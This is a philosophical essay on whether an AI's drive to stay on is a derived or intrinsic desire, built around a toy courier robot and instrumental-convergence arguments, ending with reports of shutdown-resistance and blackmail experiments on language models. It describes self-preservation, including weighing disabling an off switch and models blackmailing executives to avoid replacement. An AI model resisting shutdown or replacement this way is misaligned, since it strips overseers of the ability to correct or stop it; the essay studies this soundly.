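1. The parcel probably won't arrive unless Unit 7 keeps running, so Unit 7 should keep running.
2. I am Unit 7, so I should keep running.

Anyone who wants the parcel delivered can take the first step. Another courier, Unit 8, with the same goal and information, would also want Unit 7 to keep running and might ask the engineer to postpone Unit 7's shutdown. If Unit 7 has lost the record of its own name and reads that Unit 7's battery is nearly empty, it may send Unit 7 a warning, or drive past the charger looking for Unit 7, as Perry went round the counter. It stops and charges only when it stores "I am Unit 7".

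Unlike the belief that charging would help to get the parcel delivered, "I am Unit 7" is not a means-end belief, because it isn't about one thing helping to bring about another. The program's running amounts to Unit 7's running rather than causing it. The second step identifies a thing that the program refers to by name with the thing whose wheels the program controls.

This identification can change what the program does without changing what it values. Keeping Unit 7 running was worth 7, on the earlier figures. Suppose that both couriers will soon run out of power, that there is time for only one of them to charge, and that Unit 8 is too far from the parcel to deliver it. Because of a damaged record, the program thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that it is Unit 7. Its options are then worth:

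taking the charger: 0.3 × 7 = 2.1

leaving it for the other courier: 0.7 × 7 = 4.9

The program should leave the charger free. If it then learns for certain that it is Unit 7, taking the charger is worth 7 and leaving it is worth 0, so it should charge. Keeping Unit 7 running is worth 7 both before and after the news. The program has learned only which of its actions would keep Unit 7 running. The news has the same role in the calculation as the other passenger's report about the drinks machine, since both change the chance that an action will serve the goal.

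The belief would add further value only if the program also cared about itself. Suppose the engineer proves to the program, after it has started charging, that it is Unit 8 after all. A program that cares only about the parcel will leave the charger to the other courier. If it stayed, and neither habit nor a failure to update its beliefs explained this, that would be evidence that it had come to want its own operation for its own sake.

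The steps can also come in a different order. Unit 7 could first combine "I am Unit 7" with what it knows about the delivery and conclude "the parcel probably won't arrive unless I keep running". This ordinary means-end belief then combines with the goal. Here the identification is used only to form the belief, and Sinhababu's rule about how reasoning creates desires covers the rest. In either order, a belief creates a desire only with the help of an earlier goal.

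### Whether action needs an "I"

Some philosophers doubt that the second step requires any special kind of belief. Stokke distinguishes two claims that people often conflate: that intentional action requires first-person thoughts, and that we must change our general theory of belief and desire to account for such thoughts. Cappelen and Dever reject the first claim in *Acting Without Me*, and Magidor calls the second claim part of a "myth".

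The sceptics point out that Perry's story works just as well without "I". In a parody by Cappelen and Dever, a shopper is looking for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess. She keeps passing Superman, and stops to tell him to clean up only when she realises that he is Clark Kent. Like Perry, she had believed something about the right person under the wrong name. Morgan (2023) explains the sceptics' position by comparing first-person thoughts to mammals native to Wyoming or France. Those mammals share important features, such as warm blood, but only the ones that all mammals share. First-person thoughts may likewise have nothing important in common beyond what they share with other thoughts.

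Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, accepts that the familiar cases don't answer the sceptics, and offers one in which nobody is confused about who anyone is. A bear chases Ninan while he is walking with a friend. They both believe that the bear is chasing him and will maul him unless he curls up and plays dead, and they both want him not to be mauled. They agree about all the relevant facts and about what they want to happen, yet he curls up and his friend calls for help. The difference seems to be that he takes himself to be the one the bear is chasing, while she takes herself to be his companion.

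The sceptics reply that the two hikers have different actions available to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* illustrates this with François, who ducks, and Anais, who runs for help. On Cappelen and Dever's view, they can have exactly the same beliefs and desires and still act differently, because "François ducks" describes something that François can do and Anais can't. Ninan answers that curling up is also an action, and either hiker could do it. If one hiker's beliefs and desires explain why he curls up, his friend, who has the same ones, should curl up too. A sceptic might say that those beliefs and desires support only the conclusion that *he* should curl up. But we would still need to explain why that thought moves his muscles and not hers.

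Wiring could make the connection in a machine. Suppose identical planning software in both couriers produces the instruction "Unit 7 goes to the charger". A cable in Unit 7 carries this instruction to the wheels, but nothing in Unit 8 responds to it. Unit 7 goes to charge even though neither machine has stored anything like "I am Unit 7".

Cappelen and Dever argue that some agents already act without first-person attitudes. Apple decides to cut the price of a phone in order to increase its profits, but it has no body to keep track of and no point of view from which things are near or far. They imagine that Apple has a policy of never recording information about itself. It could still know which materials phones require, want phones to sell, and buy the materials cheaply. One could object that Apple acts only through employees who think of themselves as "I". Cappelen and Dever reply that a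 corporation could consist entirely of robots or computer programs and still act. They accept that corporations have first-person states if this means only "whatever states produce action", but they think nothing interesting follows from that.

Their argument shows at most that a system can act without a belief like "I am Unit 7", so Unit 7 may still use one. José Luis Bermúdez, whose book Cappelen and Dever review in *Understanding 'I'*, argues that a person can have every impersonal belief and desire that would explain an action and still not perform it, if she believes that she isn't the person concerned. We could test whether this is true of Unit 7 by changing its stored name to "Unit 8". If it still goes to charge whenever it reads that Unit 7's battery is low, its wiring links that reading directly to the action. If it doesn't go, its behaviour depends on a stored identification, which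 can be false and which combines with its other information. That makes the identification a belief in the undemanding sense in which Unit 7 believes anything, whether or not it calls for a new theory of belief.

Action might require a belief about "now" even if it doesn't require one about "I". Perry describes a professor who knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon but gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts now. Unit 7 could likewise know for days that its shutdown is at half past eleven and still miss its chance to postpone it, if it didn't realize that the time had come. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he meant in 1979.

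### One desire or two

Unit 7 now wants Unit 7 to run and wants itself to run. *Selfless Desires* (Nolan 2005) gives a reason to think that these desires differ in content, meaning that they are desires for different things. Two amnesiacs, D and E, wake up in identical hospital wards and learn that D faces hours of painful surgery. Each may want not to be D. Neither is wishing that D were not D, which is impossible, and E's wish is satisfied while D's is not. Similarly, a courier that doesn't know its own name could want Unit 7 to run without wanting itself to run. If we count desires by content, Unit 7 gains a new one at the second step.

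Ninan's bear example complicates this way of counting. Philosophers have used content both to capture agreement, so that two people who want the same thing to happen have desires with the same content, and to explain action, so that people whose beliefs and desires have the same contents can be expected to act alike. Ninan uses the example to show that content can't do both, because the hikers agree but act differently. The couriers do too, since Unit 7 goes to the charger while Unit 8 keeps out of its way. Unit 7's wish to keep running is the same wish that Unit 8 has on its behalf if content is what they agree about, but it is a wish that Unit 8 lacks if content is what explains their actions.

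Even if the contents differ, Unit 7 may have no extra state. Smith could say that its first-person desire consists of its goal, its means-end belief and its belief about which system it is, suitably combined. On the separate-state view, these three states would cause a further one, which might persist for a while after Unit 7 learned that it was really Unit 8.

### Whether every desire is about oneself

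Lewis's theory of desire seems to remove the gap between the impersonal goal and the first-person desire. He proposes that to want something is always to want to have a certain property, in a broad sense of "property" that includes living in a certain sort of world. Let P be the set of possible worlds in which the parcel arrives by noon. Unit 7's goal is then a desire to be a member of the set

{x : x lives in a world in P}

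On Lewis's account, the goal was in first-person form from the start, because Unit 7 wanted to live in a world where the parcel arrives. But that isn't a desire about Unit 7's own survival. Either everything in a world has the property of living in a world where the parcel arrives or nothing does, whereas some things in a world have the property of still running at noon and others don't. So even on this account, when Unit 7 comes to want to keep running, it wants a different kind of property.

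Lewis's gods show that a system could have desires about what the world is like without having any about who it is in that world. The gods look at their world, find it very good, and want to live in that world and no other, but neither minds which god he is. If one came to want to be the god who throws down manna, he would gain a desire without wanting the world to be any different.

Lewis remarks that a saintly crusader who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery is something like a snob who wants to live in a better part of town, since each wants to be somewhere nice. Nolan thinks this misdescribes the crusader, who wants there to be no misery whether or not she exists. Nolan would much rather that his parents had lived happily without ever having children than that someone had tortured them to death before he was conceived. He exists in neither world, so his preference can't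 be about where he is, and Lewis's theory therefore can't represent it.

Unit 7's goal looks like one of Nolan's selfless desires. The goal as the programmers stated it would also be satisfied if nobody had ever built Unit 7 and a van delivered the parcel instead. Nolan concedes that Lewis's theory works for most decisions, because people who are making a decision know that they exist. This applies to Unit 7's decision about the shutdown, since a program that stops at half past eleven has still existed. But if Nolan is right, being able to rewrite a goal in the first person doesn't show that the goal was already about the agent.

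### What "I" could pick out for an AI

Unit 7 has so far been one program controlling one set of wheels, so it had only one thing to call "I". A large AI model has several. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. A company can run many copies of the model from the same weights at once, each working on its own task, and each copy is called an instance. The company may later train a new version to replace the model. "I" could refer to the instance, the weights or the whole line of versions, and something different would threaten each.

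| What "I" picks out | What would end it | How a system might protect it |
|---|---|---|
| One running instance | Closing that instance | Delay the shutdown |
| The weights | Deleting every copy of them, or overwriting them in further training | Keep a copy somewhere safe |
| A line of successors | Training no further versions | Help to produce the next version |

If a system wanted its continued existence for its own sake, what it meant by "I" would determine what it protected. An instance that identified with its weights might not mind being closed but would resist their deletion. An instance that identified with a line of successors might accept even the deletion of its weights if a new version was ready.

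A system whose interest in survival comes only from a goal is different, because what has to be protected depends on the goal. If only one instance has worked out how to get the parcel through the traffic, and there is no time to pass this on, that instance has to keep running. If any copy of the model could do the job, it matters more that someone can still start one. For a goal that takes decades, the system may need successors that share the goal. An instance learns from the belief "I am that system" whether it is one of the things the goal requires, and so what it can do about that.

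Copies can make this belief unreliable. Suppose an engineer restores a backup of Unit 7's program on a second machine while the first is still carrying the parcel. Both programs now store "I am the one carrying the parcel", but this is true only of the first. Perry would say that they are in the same belief state but believe different things, because each has a belief about itself. He says the same of all the shoppers who have thought "I am making a mess". Their shared state leads each shopper to look in his own cart, just as the programs' shared state will lead each program to ask for its own shutdown to be postponed.

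If the programs care only about the parcel, they want the same outcome, so the second program will withdraw its request once it learns that it has no parcel. If each also wanted to keep running for its own sake, correcting the mistake would not settle the conflict. They would be like the amnesiacs who each want not to be D, because satisfying one program's desire would do nothing to satisfy the other's.

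"I" could also refer to something shorter-lived than an instance. Lewis describes a man who lies awake all night wondering what time it is. The man may know when and where he is spending the night, so Lewis concludes that the one who wonders is a brief stage of him, such as the stage at 3:49, which doesn't know that it is the one at 3:49. Suppose Unit 7's "I" referred only to its stage at eleven o'clock. That stage can't survive until noon whatever it does. But if it has the goal of getting the parcel delivered, it will still ask the engineer to postpone the shutdown so that later stages can finish the job, doing for them what Unit 8 does for Unit 7.

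## What an AI's drive to stay on would consist in

Unit 7 asks the engineer to postpone its shutdown because the parcel probably won't arrive otherwise. A program that waters a greenhouse or calculates digits of pi could reason the same way. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals, including survival, are useful for so many other goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

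### From almost any goal to staying on

Bostrom calls a goal "final" if an agent pursues it for its own sake. His argument about survival is short, and we can set it out in five steps:

1. The agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. In many situations, if the agent is still around later, it can then do things that make the goal more likely to succeed.
3. So in those situations, being around later makes the goal more likely to succeed.
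4. So the agent has an instrumental reason to try to be around later.
5. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise such reasons and act on them. So many intelligent agents, with many different goals, will probably try to survive.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about how to achieve goals, so the fifth step is plausible almost by definition. The second step depends on the agent's circumstances, and it fails if someone else would do the job equally well.

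The fourth step moves from the value of *being* around to a reason to *try* to be around, and trying can have drawbacks. Gallow makes the general point in *Instrumental Divergence* with the example of becoming a billionaire. Being one might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

Unit 7 can face the same problem. To make small differences easier to see, let the parcel's arrival now be worth 100. As before, the parcel has a 90 per cent chance of arriving if Unit 7 runs and a 20 per cent chance if it is off, so running is worth 90 − 20 = 70 more. Suppose the engineer grants half of all requests for a postponement. Unit 7 could also disable the off switch, which it expects to work six times in ten, but if it fails the engineer will send the parcel back to the warehouse and it won't arrive at all. The options are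 then worth:

asking: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55

disabling the switch: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0 = 54

accepting the shutdown: 20

Unit 7 should ask. It has a strong reason to stay on, but we can't tell from this alone how far it will go to do so.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis, which concerns a wide range of goals, by supposing that we know nothing about an agent's desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia that follows the expected-value rule, and he randomly assigns the value Sia gives to each possible world. These values are independent of one another, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it. He proves that for any two acts, Sia is then as likely to prefer the first as the second. So if Sia must either allow a shutdown or prevent it, it is equally likely to prefer either. Sia might care directly about whether it is running,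 but it is as likely to be against running as in favour of it.

Some biases do appear when there are more options or several choices in a row, including one towards acts with more predictable results and another towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can keep its desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. The three possible outcomes are keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If the values of these outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so keeping its desires is the better choice two times in three.

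Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that lead to further choices. An agent must survive to make further choices, but he shows that this bias can still favour risking death over staying safe. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. More of the available plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so if Sia commits to a whole plan in advance, randomly drawn desires will usually lead it to play.

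This is a good objection to anyone who infers a drive to survive from intelligence alone. It doesn't affect the calculation for Unit 7, which has a known goal and gives its own running no value either way. Nobody draws an AI system's desires at random. Gallow grants that assumption for the sake of argument, but says that training a system for a task may well make it more likely to want to do that task. A defender of Bostrom can add that developers usually want results that take time, and rarely want a system to aim at its own shutdown. That seems right, but the argument then depends on which goals training produces, and Gallow says we can learn that only from empirical work. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still use instrumental convergence as a reason to expect AI systems to seek power and self-preservation.

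### A tendency and what underlies it

By "drives", Omohundro meant only "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", a definition Bostrom quotes. This doesn't describe the state that makes a system protect itself, though the word "drive" can suggest that it does. *Instrumental succession* reports that some writers objected to the word, and to Omohundro's talk of what systems "want", because it implies human-like desire. Bostrom objects that a drive sounds like a felt tug that willpower might resist. He points out that most adults have good reason to fill out their tax returns, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

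We can therefore use the five steps to predict what an agent will do, but they don't settle what Unit 7's derived survival state is. For Smith, that state is only the goal the program already had, suitably related to its beliefs about what the delivery depends on and which system it is.

On the separate-state view, the three states cause a fourth. In a program, the fourth state might be a stored value of 70 for continuing to run, which the program uses without recalculating it. Like the robot's stored value for tokens, this value can outlast the goal and beliefs that produced it, until the program recalculates it.

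Chan would say that Unit 7 has an intention to stay on until noon and no instrumental desire. This account suits a program that settles on a plan and then works out the details. It works less well for a program that compares all its options afresh every second and never settles on one.

Nagel's argument leads to a fourth verdict. Unit 7 charges its battery because charging will keep it running, so it wants to keep running, but this desire may be a by-product, like the runner's victory, that did nothing to cause the charging. Smith and Nagel can both deny that Unit 7 has an extra state, but they disagree about whether the desire causes the charging. On Smith's view it does, because the desire consists of the states that make the program charge the battery. Nagel can still say that the original goal is a cause, because he never claimed that all desires are by-products.

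A different approach starts from the job people have given the system. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, treats advanced AI systems as artefacts, whose ends come from outside through design, training and use. Aristotle held that once we suppose an end, certain things become necessary for it. Wood is not by nature something to sleep on, but once someone decides to make a bed from it, the frame has to be stable and roughly level. Fourie calls this hypothetical necessity and thinks many instrumental goals arise from it. Unit 7 has to keep running to complete its delivery, given the time the delivery takes and the state of the depot, even if no programmer thought of this.

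This explains why the same tendency could appear in systems with very different designs, but not how it gets into them. A bed needs to be stable but does nothing to stabilise itself. Unit 7 protects itself because it represents its own running as something the delivery depends on, and the four verdicts above are about that representation and what it produces. "Necessity" is also a little strong, since the parcel still has a 20 per cent chance of being delivered without Unit 7.

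Fourie adds that some self-protective behaviour may be accidental, as when Aristotle's man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays him a debt. Suppose a rule stops an AI courier from shutting down while it has an open job, and a fault in the depot's records keeps every job marked as open. The courier will never shut down, although none of its goals depends on staying on. Someone who saw only its behaviour could easily conclude that it wanted to survive.

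### Concern for the future without a prior goal

All four verdicts start from the goal about the parcel. Nagel's account of prudence might allow a system to care about its future without such a goal, because it holds that people need no separate desire for their future to go well.

A new courier, Unit 9, might have no goal today but know that engineers will give it one tomorrow morning. By the expected-value rule, nothing has value to Unit 9 yet, so it has no reason to charge if its battery starts to run down tonight. If Nagel is right, and if Unit 9 represents itself as one agent lasting from today until tomorrow, then tomorrow's reasons might move it to charge tonight. A belief about itself would then have produced a concern for its future without an existing desire, which Sinhababu says can't happen in humans.

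A Humean who saw Unit 9 plug itself in would look for a goal that its designers had overlooked, such as a score that training had taught it to maximise over many days. Nagel's argument about prudence also doesn't fully extend to survival. The woman who is going to Italy has reason to learn Italian because she *will* be there in June, but her reasons in June don't obviously give her a reason to make sure that she exists then. If Unit 9's battery dies tonight, there will be no Unit 9 tomorrow to have a goal it can't pursue. Nagel's argument therefore supports looking after a future self that one expects to have, but it would need a further premise to support making sure that self exists.

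Bostrom's account of intelligence doesn't require prudence in Nagel's sense. He discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future, except for future Tuesdays, and would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still be very good at working out how to get what he wants. An AI system could likewise be very intelligent and completely indifferent to its future.

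Bostrom uses such cases to defend his orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. The Humean theory would support this thesis, because it implies that a system couldn't acquire a new final goal just by reasoning from what it had learned. But Bostrom doesn't rely on that theory. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, he says, a system might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might even have nothing that clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

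### The replacement test

If Unit 7 wants to keep running only so that the parcel gets delivered, staying on is worth 0 to it when an equally good courier can take over. If it also had an intrinsic desire to survive, worth 10, staying on would still be worth 10.

Bostrom argues that software whose only goal is its task need not place much importance on preserving one particular copy or body if it can easily move to another machine or copy itself exactly. It has more reason to ensure that something continues to pursue the goal.

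The test depends on what Unit 7 believes about the replacement. If it thinks the other courier has only an 85 per cent chance, staying on is worth (0.9 − 0.85) × 100 = 5, even though it has no desire to survive. Let *r* be the program's own estimate of the parcel's chances if it shuts down, and let *s* be the value it gives to its survival for its own sake. Then

value of staying on = 100 × (0.9 − r) + s

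| What Unit 7 believes | Goal only (s = 0) | Goal and desire to survive (s = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement (r = 0.2) | 70 | 80 |
| Slightly worse replacement (r = 0.85) | 5 | 15 |
| Equally good replacement (r = 0.9) | 0 | 10 |

An engineer could estimate the value of staying on by attaching a penalty to postponement and finding the largest penalty the program will accept. But a result of 10 might come from a desire to survive or from a belief that the replacement will succeed only 80 per cent of the time. To tell which, the engineer could ask the program how likely the replacement is to succeed, or could increase the value of the parcel. If the parcel becomes worth 200, doubt about the replacement makes staying on worth 200 × 0.1 = 20, while a desire to survive still makes it worth 10.

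A positive result can also have other causes, since a habit, a value stored before the replacement arrived, or a fault like the one in the depot's records could keep the program running. A negative result is not conclusive either. A program that wanted to survive might act as if it didn't mind being replaced because it expected engineers to remove that desire if they found it.

The test fits well with a criticism of Bostrom in Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Sharadin accepts that we have an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes our goals, but he asks what "promote" means. He gives a counterexample to the definition that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. Artie has applied for a job and will get it only by doing nothing. Doing nothing can't make success more likely than doing nothing would, so by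 this definition Artie can't promote his goal in the one way that would work.

Sharadin prefers to compare an act with a particular alternative. If *x* and *y* are two acts and G is the goal, then

doing *x* rather than *y* promotes G if and only if P(G | x) > P(G | y)

Sharadin disputes Bostrom's claim that almost any agent has reason to acquire vast resources. Acquiring vast resources would promote almost any goal better than acquiring none, but agents rarely face only those two options, and vast resources often promote a goal no better than moderate ones. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin adds that even where having more would help, pursuing more may be harder and riskier than pursuing less.

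Sharadin's argument is about resources, but the same comparison applies to survival. Staying on promotes the delivery compared with stopping with no replacement, because 0.9 is greater than 0.2, but not compared with handing the parcel to an equally good courier. The claim that Unit 7 has a reason to survive is therefore incomplete until we say what else it could do. Survival is a harder case for Sharadin than money, because a system facing shutdown may have no moderate option. Engineers can create one by providing a replacement, or by saving the program's state so that they can restart it in time.

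Sharadin also considers the theory that an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. If the parcel is still in the depot, the world matches the goal no better with Unit 7 running than with it off, so staying on doesn't yet promote the delivery. This seems too strict, since charging the battery before setting out wouldn't promote the delivery either. Sharadin notes that defenders of this theory usually accept that an act can also promote a goal by making success more likely.

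### When the parcel arrives or the goal changes

Once the parcel has arrived, its arrival no longer depends on whether Unit 7 runs. If Unit 7 has no other goals, staying on is worth 0, and an intrinsic desire to survive would again leave a value of 10. But if Unit 7 thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the confirmation is a mistake and the parcel is still in the depot, staying on is worth 0.02 × 70 = 1.4. So a program that asks for five more minutes to check the doorstep may still care only about the parcel.

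Unit 7 may also have acquired more than one goal. Fourie points out that people can impose different ends on the same system through training, deployment and the institutions that use it. The programmers may have wanted one parcel delivered, while the training rewarded couriers for their deliveries over a whole year. If Unit 7 resists shutdown after noon, engineers need to rule out a longer-term goal of this kind before they conclude that it values survival for its own sake.

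Suppose instead that the parcel is still waiting when the engineers decide to change Unit 7's goal to sorting letters. If nobody else then works on the delivery, the parcel's chance of being delivered falls to 20 per cent. So by its present goal, Unit 7 should value keeping that goal at 70, the same as staying on. Bostrom thinks that for software, preserving a final goal is in a sense even more fundamental than survival. He allows exceptions, such as an agent changing its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

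Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument is about means-rationality, and they argue that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take a required means to any goal it has. Suppose Unit 7 deletes its goal at ten o'clock and ignores the parcel at eleven. By then it no longer has the goal, so it isn't neglecting the means to anything it is trying to achieve.

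An obvious reply is that Unit 7 made its mistake at ten, when it still had the goal and could see that deleting it would probably leave the parcel in the depot. Keeping the goal was then a means to the delivery. One could object that keeping a goal is unlike other means, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it when it goes unachieved. But means-rationality is about whether an agent takes the means to its ends, not whether it succeeds.

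Another possible defence relies on the principle, which Broome accepts, that an agent ought not to intend an end while neglecting a means it believes necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* counts dropping the end as one way to comply, so perhaps Unit 7 may drop its goal. However, the principle only covers how an agent can become consistent. It doesn't show that dropping the goal was sensible by the standard of the goal Unit 7 had at the time.

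Whichever side is right about rationality, what Unit 7 will do depends on how it evaluates the future. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, V_now the program's present values, and V_t the values it will have at t. It could add up either of these:

Σ V_now(s_t)

Σ V_t(s_t)

A program that uses the first sum evaluates the whole future by its present goal, so it will usually try to keep that goal. A program that uses the second sum evaluates each moment by whatever goal it will have then. It would do well to replace its goal about the parcel with one that is easier to satisfy, such as that letters exist. Southan and colleagues' argument does not affect the prediction for the first kind of program.

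If Unit 7 receives the new goal, it may go on protecting itself to sort letters. On the constitutive view, its old desire to stay on has ended and another has begun, because the goal was part of the desire. On the separate-state view, a single stored entry could remain throughout, supported first by the parcel goal and then by the letter goal. The behaviour would look the same in both cases. The engineers would learn more by giving Unit 7 a goal that doesn't require it to keep running, such as recording the temperature once. If it still resists shutdown after recording the temperature, the entry may have outlasted the goal that produced it.

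### Where the choice of theory makes a difference

If Unit 7 calculates the value of every option from its goal and beliefs before each choice, Smith and his opponents predict the same behaviour in every case above. They disagree only about whether to count the result as another desire, and an engineer can use either description.

The disagreement matters in practice for a program that stores its conclusions. An engineer who thinks Unit 7's desire to stay on is nothing more than its goal and beliefs will expect it to stop resisting as soon as she brings in a replacement. But if the program still has an entry that gives running a value of 70, it may resist until something makes it recalculate. If there is no replacement, deleting the entry won't help for long, because the program can derive it again from the goal and the same beliefs. If there is no separate entry, the engineer has nothing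 to delete and must change the goal, the beliefs or the situation. Fourie favours managing instrumental goals in this last way, for example by making a system plan less far ahead, because he thinks nobody can remove them the way one removes a software bug.

Chan's view also matters for the design of such a program. If the program stores an intention to stay on until noon, and intentions resist reconsideration, the engineer needs to know which events will make it reconsider. A program that reopens its plans only when its battery is low could keep to its plan all morning after a replacement arrives, even though it has recorded the arrival.

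It matters whether Unit 7 wants survival for its own sake, however it stores its values. A replacement courier removes Unit 7's reason to resist shutdown if it ultimately cares only about the parcel, but not if it also wants survival for its own sake. The difference also affects what Unit 7 would lose by being shut down. If all its desires are ultimately about the parcel, and the replacement delivers it, the shutdown frustrates none of them.

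## What experiments on AI models can show

We know why Unit 7 protects itself because we chose its goal and its beliefs. With a large AI model, experimenters have to change one thing at a time and see whether its self-protective behaviour changes. As with Unit 7, a model that protects itself only for the sake of a goal should stop once the goal no longer matters or it expects an equally good successor, while a model that values survival for its own sake should continue.

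Resistance could also have less to do with the model's goals. A language model first learns to continue text that people have written, including stories about computers that fight for their lives, so it may be playing a character. If so, its resistance should vary with how closely the situation resembles fiction, even when the resemblance makes no difference to its goal. Or training may have given the model a habit of arguing against shutdown, or of continuing whatever it is doing. Like the rats' lever-pressing, a habit should change little when the model learns that the behaviour no longer serves a purpose.

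### An unfinished task

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

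The researchers then kept the task and changed the instructions. Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2 per cent in o3 and 0 in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if this interfered with their task left Grok 4 at 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over literally everything else. (Accounts of this last result conflict, since *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives about 90 per cent for Grok 4 under the strong instruction.)

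Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that unclear instructions explain much of the effect. A model told to solve all the problems and also to accept a shutdown halfway through must guess which instruction matters more. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the DeepMind team also explained that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next task. The models still complied when the team told them they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

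The threat of being wiped should matter a great deal to a model that values its survival, so this is good evidence against a strong intrinsic desire to survive in those models, but not against a derived survival state. If a model takes its goal from its instructions, telling it to put shutdown first changes the goal so that staying on no longer serves it. If a model wrongly thinks the maths matters more and keeps running, it is protecting itself as a means of finishing the maths. The DeepMind explanation is therefore compatible with the resistance having come from a goal.

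More recent models rarely resist requests to stop during ordinary programming work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted such requests into recorded programming sessions and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from the authorised operator. Across three sets of tasks, they failed to comply with 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of requests. Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7 per cent on one set, but GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three.

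On one set of tasks, Fable 5's rate of not complying with stop requests was 0 per cent with the signature check and 23 per cent without it. Fable 5 may have treated the unsigned requests as possible forgeries. When the researchers hid stop requests in data files, where a model should ignore them, Fable 5 stopped in 1 of 32 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26. Someone who saw only Fable 5's 23 per cent rate might have mistaken caution about forged messages for a wish to keep running.

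One of the requests to stop also said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the model's changes. Models resisted this request least on all three sets of tasks. In sessions recorded from real developers, they failed to comply 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain request to stop. A derived survival state would explain the difference, because staying on would serve no purpose once the task was cancelled. But the models may simply comply more readily when a request gives a reason, as this one did.

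Some models explained their resistance much as Unit 7 would. Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine but still asked to postpone it, because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. In the developers' sessions, about a quarter of the non-compliant responses put the task first. But on one of the other sets, about half gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the cause of the behaviour. Biyani and colleagues also point out that all the goals came from the models' instructions, so the results don't show what a model would do for a goal it had acquired in training. Their test also would not detect a model that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown.

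### A threat of replacement without a conflict of goals

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" varied the model's goal and the threat to the model separately. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the study, in which sixteen models handled email for fictional companies. In some versions, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it. In others, the company's plans conflicted with a goal the researchers had given the model, such as promoting American industry. The researchers measured how often the models did something harmful, such as leaking secrets or blackmailing the executive.

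| | No threat of replacement | Threat of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict of goals | No blackmail, and a single leak by one model | High rates of harmful behaviour |
| Conflict of goals | Leaks in 4 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model | Blackmail in 79 to 96 per cent of runs by five leading models |

The leaks show that models will do harm for a goal even when their survival is not at stake. So when a model faces both a conflict of goals and replacement, its blackmail doesn't show that it wants to survive. The condition with a threat of replacement but no conflict of goals is more informative, and it closely resembles the replacement test for Unit 7. In this condition, the researchers gave the model no explicit goal and told it that its successor would perform better and have exactly the same goals. Salib reports high rates of harmful behaviour here too.

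In an earlier test of a similar case, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs even when emails said that its replacement shared its values and was more capable. It did so more often when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. Simon Willison quotes the figure from the Claude 4 system card, in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model.

If Claude Opus 4 had cared only about its goal and had believed the emails, it should have welcomed the replacement. Suppose Unit 7's parcel has a 90 per cent chance of arriving if Unit 7 stays on and a 95 per cent chance if a better courier takes over. If its arrival is worth 100, staying on is worth 100 × (0.90 − 0.95) = −5. The 84 per cent rate therefore looks like evidence of an intrinsic desire to survive. The rate was higher when the successor had different values, which suggests that the goal mattered too.

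However, the model may not have believed what it read. In one run of the agentic misalignment study that Salib quotes, Claude Opus 4 wrote that the claim about its successor's priorities "cannot be verified", and that the model would lose all ability to advance its mandate if the wipe went ahead. A system that cared only about its goal might reason this way if it distrusted the executive. Claude Opus 4 also wrote that self-preservation was "critical", which fits either explanation.

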